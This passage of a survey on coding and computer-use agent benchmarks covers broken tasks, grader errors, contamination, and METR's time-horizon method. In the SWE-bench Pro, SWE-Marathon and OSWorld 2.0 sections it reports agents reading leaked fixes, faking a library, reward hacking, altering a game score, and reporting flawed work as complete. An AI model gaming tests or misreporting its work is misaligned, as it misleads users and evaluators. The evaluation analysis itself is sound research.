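OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months after making it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. The familiar faults included tests that required unstated details and tests that failed to check part of the request. An earlier independent audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

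A model could score 80.3% even if 30% of the tasks were broken, partly because some of the broken tasks were too easy. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. But a correct solution could still fail on about a quarter of the tasks. Agents probably passed some of those by guessing what the tests required, or by remembering or finding the original fix.

The agents worked in containers, sealed copies of each project, that included git history from after the fix, so an agent could read the answer with an ordinary command. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared scores with and without this later history. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, GPT-5.4 lost about three points, and several other models hardly changed. The models that lost most tended to look through the history without being told to. Instructing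 two of Alibaba's Qwen models to inspect it raised their scores by 17 and 21 points. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings over this kind of copying before OpenAI published its audit.

Internet access gave models a second way to cheat. Scale AI found that one leading model had copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of those tasks, about two thirds, so the copying had inflated its score considerably but was not needed for most of them.

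Companies still quote the original public set, and the scores depend heavily on who runs the test. In September 2026, Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, listed a top score of 61.5% among models that Scale AI ran with one shared scaffold. Its list of scores that companies reported for their own models had Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9%. The two lists cover different models, so the gap is not due to the scaffold alone.

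### The repaired benchmark

Scale AI and Reflection AI published a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro in October 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded another 89. AI agents looked for faults first, and 23 engineers then spent 404 hours checking what the agents had flagged. When an engineer rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original solution tried to solve the task from the new text. The team kept the change only if the second engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

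One repaired task concerns a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The original instructions were to use the name of an application's folder if the program cannot read the application's name. Agents did this and returned "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". No agent had solved the task until an engineer added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending. All five systems in the comparison then solved it.

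The new set-up also closes the known leaks. The agent can connect only to the model that runs it, and the grader applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project. Some agents that could not download a missing software library had made a fake one outside the project's code, so their solutions passed where they had been working but failed in the fresh copy.

Scores went up. The table gives results for some of the systems on all 642 remaining tasks and on a "Hard" group of 51 that several kinds of model had failed.

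| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Claude Opus 5 failed only four tasks. This is strong evidence that flaws in the benchmark caused many of the earlier failures, and that current agents do not need to look up the answer to do well. With so few failures, the benchmark can no longer rank the best models, but Dan and colleagues say it is still useful for comparing cheaper models and for checking that a new version of an agent has not become worse.

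The 99.4% figure has two weaknesses. Part of the audit looked at tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed, so it was more likely to find faults that hurt those models than faults that hurt others. More importantly, the original fixes are older than the models, so a model may have learned them in training. Blocking the internet stops an agent from looking up an answer during the test, but the new set-up cannot rule out that the model already knew it.

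In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would include the results of any audits, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on the tasks that remain after cleaning. The second score is especially useful to a buyer because the same models can get mediocre scores on the original tasks and nearly perfect scores on the repaired ones.

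### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench provides a second line of evidence because contributors write its tasks for the benchmark instead of taking them from old pull requests. The agent works at a command line to write and debug code, set up software or repair a broken system. Terminal-Bench still has some of the same difficulties. Its data are public, and the main protection against training on them is a "canary string", which works only if developers comply with it. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* describes the string as a marker that serves as a request to developers to leave the data out.

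Terminal-Bench 2.0 came out in November 2025 with 89 tasks. Its maintainers later fixed 28 of them, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. In some, outside software had changed since the task was written. Others gave the agent too little time or had instructions that did not match the tests. In mid-2026, the official leaderboard for the corrected version listed GPT-5.5 at 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 83.1%. GPT-6 Astra reached 87.4% in September, so this test was also approaching its ceiling.

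Terminal-Bench 3.0 added tasks beyond ordinary programming, such as chip designs, mathematical proofs and engineering drawings. It also moved the grader into a separate container, which prevents many forms of reward hacking.

The latest version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, appeared in August 2026. The maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that had become too easy and two whose solutions were publicly available. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely reach, so a low score is less likely to mean that an agent ran out of time. The maintainers see "lots of room to improve" on this version, in both cost and performance. They also changed the numbering so that a new first digit means everyone must run the test again, so a score of 87.4% on version 2.1 cannot be compared with any score on 4.0.

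Terminal-Bench supports the view that agents have improved at more than recalling old GitHub fixes. It also suggests that faulty tasks are normal, since nearly a third of the tasks in version 2.0 needed repair even though people had written them specifically to test agents.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

Tests can show that code works in certain cases. Maintainers also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change later. METR has run two studies of how much difference these additional criteria make.

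In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions in full, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged without more work.

All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one acceptable. The original programmers had taken about 1.3 hours per task, so an agent's passing solution could still save time. These are rough estimates from a few cases, and the two projects have unusually high standards.

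The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was larger, and its reviewers were four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 solutions by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had all merged years earlier. The reviewers were not told which solutions came from an AI.

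The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. Reviewers evidently disagree a lot about what is acceptable, so METR measured the agents against this figure instead of 100%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's solutions, for example, its adjusted score was 50%.

Even with this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the agents' solutions that had passed the tests. The agents' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers graded them. Some solutions had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. Newer Claude models did better on code quality, while GPT-5 was noticeably weaker than Anthropic's models in this area.

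METR also checked whether the tests reject good solutions by having maintainers review 31 solutions that had failed them. The tests had rejected good work on only one of the 27 issues these solutions covered. OpenAI found a far higher rate of unfair tests because it had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing. When a weaker model fails an ordinary task, it is most likely because its code is wrong.

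The study does not show that agents cannot write acceptable code, because each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model was from September 2025, so the rejection rate may well be lower now. Acceptance by maintainers appeared to be rising more slowly than test scores, but this depended on which models METR included.

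### How much of the rise survives on fresh tasks

Three benchmarks from 2026 have stricter grading or use tasks closer to work that models have not seen before. The best agents do much worse on them.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on private code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet. Claude Fable 5.1 did best in September 2026, solving 38.8%, but the same model in the same scaffold scored 99.1% on the repaired SWE-bench Pro. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so one task can change the result by ten points.

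Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades solutions against detailed criteria that experienced open-source maintainers write for each task. A solution that misses an essential criterion scores zero. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Both had scored more than 50% on the previous version, which had smaller tasks and looser criteria. Cognition thus partly decides how hard the test is, and it sells its own coding agent, Devin. The tasks also come from open-source projects, so they could be contaminated.

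*SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very long software tasks, and the average attempt uses 27 million tokens. Leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks in June 2026. Agents tried some form of reward hacking in 13.8% of attempts.

Contamination cannot explain all of the gap between 99% and 40%. The newer tasks are larger, some depend on a company's unwritten rules, and the graders check more. For SWE-bench Pro, people added every requirement that the tests would check to the instructions, help that a programmer rarely gets. The commercial set could separate these causes, because its code is private but its instructions have the same format as the public ones. If today's models solved nearly all of its 276 tasks after similar repairs, memorization would have contributed little to their public scores.

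The best direct evidence comes from running the same model with and without a leak. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 88% of its SWE-bench Pro score when the later git history was removed. This suggests that the improvement is real but somewhat inflated, at least for clearly described changes to public code. On private code or under stricter grading, the best agents now succeed about 40% of the time, roughly half the 80.9% they reached on SWE-bench Verified. Because the newer tasks are also harder, that ratio probably understates how much of the rise since 2023 is real.

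## Web browsing and computer use benchmarks

Much office work takes place in browsers and desktop programs, and unlike software projects, it does not come with ready-made tests. Benchmarks for this work give the agent a computer and a task, and are scored by checking the computer afterwards. On the best-known benchmark, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes, agents now score higher than people did. On tasks that take a person more than an hour, agents do much of the work but usually leave something wrong or unfinished.

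### What the agent sees and how a script grades it

An agent can receive a web page as code, as an accessibility tree or as a screenshot. The code lists every element on the page, including many that a person never sees. The accessibility tree is a shorter list of buttons, fields and text, which browsers produce for software that reads pages aloud to blind users. The WebArena agent that clicked on element 1582 used such a list. An agent that gets only a screenshot sees what a person would see but has to work out the coordinates of each click.

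Text is easier for a language model to handle than an image of the screen, but it can be incomplete or disagree with the image. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a task in which the agent must buy two concert tickets for adjacent seats. Two of the available seats look adjacent in the seating chart, but their numbers in the page's code show they are not. Some programs offer no useful text. Excel for the web, for example, draws much of its interface as an image, so an agent can't read the cells from the page's code.

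Agents act as an ordinary user would, by clicking, typing, scrolling, dragging and pressing keyboard shortcuts. Some set-ups also let the agent run commands or code on the same machine, so it may be able to finish a task without using the program the task is about. Others rule this out. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), for example, tested Alibaba's computer-use model with only screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse.

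When the agent stops, a script usually checks the final state of the machine. WebArena's scripts compare the agent's answer with the expected text, check which page is open, or look up a record on the site. In OSWorld, the best-known desktop benchmark, each task has a script that fetches something from the machine, such as a saved file or a setting, and compares it with the expected result.

These scripts don't check how the agent completed the task. This is sensible because most tasks can be done in several ways, but it means a script can miss damage done along the way. In one test, an agent uploaded a project to the code-hosting service GitLab as instructed, and in doing so published a secret access key that someone had left in one of the files. A grader that checked only for the uploaded project would have passed the agent.

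### Web scores and the 2025 correction

By January 2025 the model behind Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, had completed 58.1% of WebArena's tasks, up from GPT-4's 14% in 2023 but below the 78% that people completed. Progress seemed even faster on other benchmarks. On WebVoyager, which uses live sites such as Amazon and Google Flights, several companies reported success rates of around 90%.

Xue, Qi and colleagues doubted that web agents were as capable as earlier results suggested. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), they introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people judge the agents' attempts. Operator completed 61% of the tasks. Most of the other agents completed about 30%, no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

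Xue and colleagues traced WebVoyager's inflated scores partly to easy tasks and a lenient grader. The benchmark covers only 15 sites, and an agent that did little more than search Google could solve about half of its tasks. The grader, a language model that judged screenshots of each attempt, often passed attempts that people rejected. Xue and colleagues built a better model judge, but it agreed with people only about 85% of the time.

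The start-up Steelman Labs argues in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) that the web and desktop benchmarks of 2024 and 2025, on which agents' reported scores ranged from 61% to 97%, mostly had static pages, clean text and a small set of allowed actions. Steelman Labs has an interest in this conclusion because it is developing a competing approach, but the Online-Mind2Web results support the claim for the agents of that time.

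BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests only whether an agent can find information. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are easy to check but hard to find, so the agent has to search, read and combine clues from many pages. gentic.news lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9% in February 2026, and OpenAI reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within about a point of that, so BrowseComp no longer separates the leading models. A high score is good evidence that an agent can find obscure facts but weak evidence that it can book a flight, because the benchmark doesn't require it to fill in a form, place an order or change anything on a site.

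### OSWorld, from 12% to above the human score

In April 2024, the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on real operating systems that involve programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP. The best early model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%, according to the benchmark tracker Steel.dev.

Some of the OSWorld tasks were faulty. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) describes a repaired version, published in July 2025, that fixed more than 300 problems. Most later scores come from this version. An OpenAI agent scored 31.3% on it that month, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. GPT-5.4 reached 75.0% in March 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% by June. In August the official table listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and a specialised system at 90.2%.

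Companies often describe these results as better than human. The human figure comes from the original tasks, before the repairs, so people might do better on the current version. The people tested were computer science students who had not used the programs before, rather than experienced office workers. The scores do show that agents can handle short desktop tasks about as well as a capable person new to the software.

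Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the agent earns credit for recognising this. *Qwen-CUA* counts 9 such tasks among the 26 that use GIMP. Its model got 8 of those 9 right, and 16 of the 17 possible ones. Part of an OSWorld score therefore reflects knowing what a program cannot do, which is a useful skill but a different one from operating the program.

Agents were also slow at first. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) reports that one agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person less than 30 seconds. The agent had to check the screen and query the model again for each small step.

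Agents with similar OSWorld scores can differ widely on a harder version of the test. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 305 longer tasks with an average of nine subgoals, each of which depends on earlier ones. The tasks use 31 applications, up from 13, and some run on unusual versions of Linux. An agent gets credit for a task only if it completes every subgoal that people judged feasible.

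Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, not far below the 83.4% that Wang and colleagues report for OSWorld. MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, fell from 75.2% to 28.9%. On the unusual versions of Linux, it completed 10.1% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5 completed 74.7%. MiniMax M3 often failed at basic operations, such as clicking the button that closes a window. Wang and colleagues suspect that developers train such models mostly on the standard Ubuntu desktop, which OSWorld also uses. If they are right, some of MiniMax M3's 75.2% on OSWorld came from familiarity with that desktop.

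A language model graded these attempts, because a script can't easily track nine dependent subgoals over hundreds of steps. Wang and colleagues first checked the model against more than 67,000 human labels. It agreed with people on whether an agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% agreement between two people. It was much worse at recognising that a subgoal was impossible, so they used human judgments for that.

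### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scores

By 2026 agents had nearly saturated the original OSWorld, but its creators did not believe agents were as good at real work as those scores suggested. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced a much harder successor with 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, up from about 30.

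In one task, the agent has to claim a user's travel expenses by following a guide in a PDF and filling in a clumsy old web portal. The receipts are in an email account and the charges are in a bank account. One receipt shows several amounts, only one of which is correct, and the employee's ID number appears only in an earlier claim. While the agent is working, a new email changes one of the figures. If the documents contradict each other, the agent should ask the user, played by a language model.

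Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, weighted by importance and difficulty. Scripts check most of them, and a language model accounts for 11.5% of the total score. All the checks apply to the final state, so an agent can make a mistake early on and still earn credit for later parts. The checkpoints give each task a score *s* between 0 and 1, and there are two ways to turn these into a result for the whole benchmark:

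- The partial score is the average of *s* over all the tasks.
- Binary completion is the share of tasks for which *s* equals 1, meaning that the agent passed every checkpoint.

Suppose an agent scores 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0 on four tasks. Its partial score is 60%, but its binary completion is 25%.

An agent can pass most checkpoints and still fail most tasks. If it had an independent 95% chance of passing each of a task's 27 checkpoints, it would complete about a quarter of such tasks (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25). Real checkpoints are not independent, since an agent that misses a new email, for example, may get several later figures wrong.

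In June 2026 the best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had a binary completion rate of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. In September, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Comparing that score with the June binary completion rate would wrongly suggest that agents had more than tripled their success rate in three months.

The two tests also used different tasks. GPT-6 Astra ran on an August release with changes to some tasks and grading, and only on the part that works without internet access. That part has 82 of the 108 tasks, according to *RSIAgent* (2026). These differences probably matter much less than the scoring rule. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.6% in Anthropic's own test and 70.2% on the offline part. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.6% at its launch and 65.7% in OpenAI's later offline test.

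Steel.dev records the conditions behind each published result. The table shows systems for which it gives both scores, along with GPT-6 Astra.

| System | Who ran the test | Partial score | Binary completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's authors | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
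| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline tasks only | 72.6% | Not given |
| Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |

GPT-6 Astra's partial score is about 18 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8's. The best binary completion rate on unmodified tasks rose from 20.6% to 32.0%. Both are substantial gains for a few months, but neither is close to a tripling. Judging by systems with similar partial scores, GPT-6 Astra's binary completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 30% to about 40%.

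The ranking also depends on whether agents get credit for partly completed tasks. Simular's agent has a higher partial score than Claude Opus 5 but finishes fewer tasks. Reported figures for Claude Fable 5.1's binary completion also differ. One is 41.7%, but benchmark co-author Mengqi Yuan put it above 45% in a talk published by Snorkel AI.

Partial-credit scores are more useful when a person will check and complete the agent's work. For example, an agent that gets 70% of an expense claim right may save that person time. If nobody will look at the claim again, one wrong amount makes it a failure, so binary completion is the more useful measure. However, binary completion can be too harsh, since it gives a trivial slip and a serious error the same score.

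### Why agents leave long tasks unfinished

The main problems for the agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* were dropping requirements that the user had stated, missing messages that arrived during the task and guessing when they should have asked, rather than basic clicking and coding. They often submitted work without checking it, and none spent as much as 7% of its actions on noticing and repairing its own mistakes.

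Forgetting also contributed to failures. Yuan describes agents that read a number near the start of a task and have lost it by step 300. An agent can therefore pass a difficult checkpoint and fail an easy one that depends on something it read much earlier. Completion rates fell as tasks got longer, and none of the models in that comparison finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

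More computation improved results but raised the cost. The Claude Opus 4.8 agent cost about $72 per task, compared with about $26 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% of tasks, but its partial score of 49.5% was only five points below that of Claude Opus 4.8, whose main advantage was in completing tasks it had started. Costs have since fallen. Simular reports a cost of $15.70 per task for its agent, which completes more tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 did.

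Agents have also become faster. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that OpenAI promotes the model as faster than a person at spreadsheets, forms and web pages. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and a human median of about 1.6 hours. This supports the claim for long tasks, though the human time is for completed tasks and the model's may include failed attempts.

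Agents on OSWorld 2.0 often avoided the interface. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its actions on code, files and direct requests to websites. Steelman Labs describes GPT-5.5 booking a hotel suite by reading the site's source code, finding the address where the booking page sends its data and sending a reservation there itself. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to change a game's recorded score instead of playing the game.

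Steelman Labs concludes that agents work around interfaces because they cannot use them properly, and that bigger models will not fix this. The hotel example alone doesn't establish that, since a direct request may be quicker and the user still gets a room. The game is different because playing it was the task. Bypassing an interface is also risky, because the page may run checks that a direct request skips.

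### Office work from screenshots alone

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent gets a short brief and some files in an online folder. It can take screenshots, click, type and scroll, but it cannot use the shortcuts of running code, opening the files directly or reading text from inside the documents. A script then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

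GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Most of their lost points came from two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% and GPT-6 Astra 99.9%. Several models lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder but could not find a fair way to separate the top models by their browser skills.

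This is strong evidence against the view that current models cannot operate an ordinary interface. It doesn't entirely refute Steelman Labs, because a spreadsheet doesn't change while the agent thinks. Agents that look, think and then act still have trouble when the screen changes in the meantime. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, for example, the agent has to make a booking while a pop-up moves around the page.

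The 98% is also more comparable to OSWorld 2.0's partial score than to its binary completion rate, because Artificial Analysis gives credit for each correct item. An agent could score 98% and still leave a small error in many of its files. The office tasks are also shorter and more clearly specified than OSWorld 2.0's. No message changes the figures partway through, and the agent doesn't have to find out which account holds a missing number.

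The remaining errors are hard for a user to notice. Agents sometimes misread a value on the screen, and such mistakes caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined in detail. Agents had instructions to finish when they believed the work was complete. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points (87%), the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. The best models had few such flawed attempts. A user who relies on the agent's own report will miss most of the errors. Running the task again may not reveal them either, because models often repeat the same mistake.

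Agents that used code instead of the browser scored two to three points higher and cost much less. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 in the browser and $0.94 with code, and one by GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.17 and $0.087. Using code is therefore often the sensible choice when the files are available. Browser skills matter most for software that can only be used through its interface, such as an old company portal.

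### When the grader is wrong

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed every attempt, including the screenshots. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the attempts, including every case on which the models disagreed.

Researchers found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the verdicts, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it. In another 4.7%, the task was broken, so no agent could have passed.

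| Benchmark | Failures checked | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

The errors reflect how each benchmark checks its tasks. WebArena compares text, and it failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. OSWorld's scripts missed valid but unanticipated solutions. One OSWorld task required agents to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. AssistantBench uses the live web, where agents ran into search engine errors and a test to keep out bots. WorkArena checks records in a business database, and Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts on its tasks.

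These percentages are rough because each benchmark had so few cases. The overall rate could plausibly be from 10% to 22%, and the reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 attempts that all of them reviewed, one reviewer called 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and another called 20.2% wrong.

The more failures an agent has, the more these errors lower its score. If 10.7% of failures are really successes, an agent with a score of 14% should have about 23%, while an agent with 80% should have about 82%. As on SWE-bench Verified, the share of failures that are wrongly judged probably rises as agents improve, because they solve the sound tasks and the faulty ones remain. Errors of this size could reverse the order of two agents a couple of points apart, but they can't explain OSWorld's rise from 12% to over 80%.

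Other audits have also found graders that are too strict. *VeriCUA* (2026) presents a system that grades an attempt by investigating the computer afterward instead of relying on a fixed script. On OSWorld, it accepted 28 attempts that the official script had failed, and the script was wrong in about 18 of those cases. *ProbeAgent* (2026) includes a manual check of 20 of its own automatically graded test environments. One had a wrong expected answer, and five others demanded an exact format that the instructions did not specify, such as the spacing around a separator.

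Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their audit did not cover attempts that passed but shouldn't have. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers both kinds of error. It requires that an agent can solve a task only if it has the skill being tested, and that a pass always means the agent solved the task. Many popular benchmarks did not meet these standards. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks in TAU-bench, the customer service benchmark, because some of the requests break the airline's rules and the correct response is to leave the database unchanged. In WebArena, a model used in the grading accepted "45+8 minutes" as the length of a journey that takes 63 minutes.

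OSWorld 2.0 reports a search for such loopholes before release. Coding agents wrote tests that tried to earn credit without doing the work, and logs of real attempts were read. In one task, which asks for the shortest walking route, a driving route would pass if the grader checked only the stops along the way.

Lenient graders may be the bigger problem in benchmarks of professional work, where the output is harder to check. *Veritas* (2026) audited 82 graders from Agents' Last Exam, a collection of tasks from many professions, and found 27 that accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Across all the benchmarks in the audit, graders more often accepted wrong answers than rejected right ones. One task asks for an analysis of patients' survival times. Its grader searches the agent's program for certain pieces of text without running it, and passed a program that had replaced the survival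 times with random numbers. A language model wrote many of these wrong answers on purpose to probe the graders, so the audit does not show how often agents have earned credit this way.

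## Measuring agents by how long a task takes a person

A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified isn't directly comparable with 20% on OSWorld 2.0, and a percentage means little once the best agents pass almost everything. METR instead times skilled people on each task, then calculates the task length at which an agent fails half the time. That length is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The time horizon of the best agents, measured by how long tasks take a person, rose from about four minutes in 2023 to roughly a working week in late 2026. METR's chart of this growth is among the best-known evidence of fast progress in AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the New York Times has compared it to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Statistical checks support the steep growth much better than they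 support the time horizon estimated for any single model.

### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. It argues that agents have less trouble with single steps than with stringing many of them together, so a task that takes a person longer should be harder for an agent. On METR's tasks, human time did turn out to be a strong predictor of success. The measurement has five steps:

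1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. The easiest amount to looking up a fact, and the longest take a person up to 30 hours.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and about four of them try each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
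3. The agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens. METR then corrects the scores for any reward hacking.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task. Length is on a logarithmic scale, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

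For 29% of the tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate of the human time because too few people succeeded or it had no valid measurement. Many tasks are variations on a theme. METR sorts the tasks into 79 families and gives each task in a large family less weight, so that one theme does not dominate the curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works on it. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

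### The formula, worked for GPT-5

The curve has a simple formula:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50% for any value of k. The arithmetic is easier with odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which equal (h/t)^k.

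METR's first results for GPT-5, as relayed by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. With both times in minutes:

(137/25)^k = 4, so k = ln 4 / ln 5.48 ≈ 0.8

With this k, the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.75 each time task length doubles. On this curve, GPT-5 has an 86% chance of completing a 15-minute task, 36% for a task twice as long as its horizon and 23% for a ten-hour task. The decline is gradual, with no sharp cutoff at any length.

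The same formula gives a horizon for any success rate. A 99% chance of success means odds of 99 to 1, and solving (137/t)^k = 99 gives a t of about 30 seconds. Taken literally, the formula implies that a user who can accept no more than one failure in a hundred could trust GPT-5 only with tasks that take a person about 30 seconds or less.

METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and such tasks are hard to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks would also ruin the result, since faulty tests in 2% of the short tasks would keep even a perfect agent below 99% at every length. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so, but that prediction about growth does not give a figure for any one model.

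The half-minute figure also depends on the shape of the curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, and describes the logistic curve as convenient but not based on an account of how solving fails. It also tried an exponential decay in success with human time. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude, but they differ a lot near 99%. If GPT-5's chance of success halved with every 137 minutes of human time, its 99% horizon would be two minutes, four times the logistic figure.

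That alternative treats failure as a risk that builds up minute by minute. A horizon curve cannot establish this because it compares different tasks, and a four-hour task may begin very differently from a two-hour one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) says evidence is still needed on whether tasks of different lengths start with comparable steps. An agent's failures also depend heavily on the task. In 83% of the cases that Nguyen and Fithian examined, all of an agent's runs at a task had the same outcome.

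### From four minutes to sixteen hours

METR's original suite, Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, describes an expanded suite of 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to reward-hack or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes for models that METR measured on both suites, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

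| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
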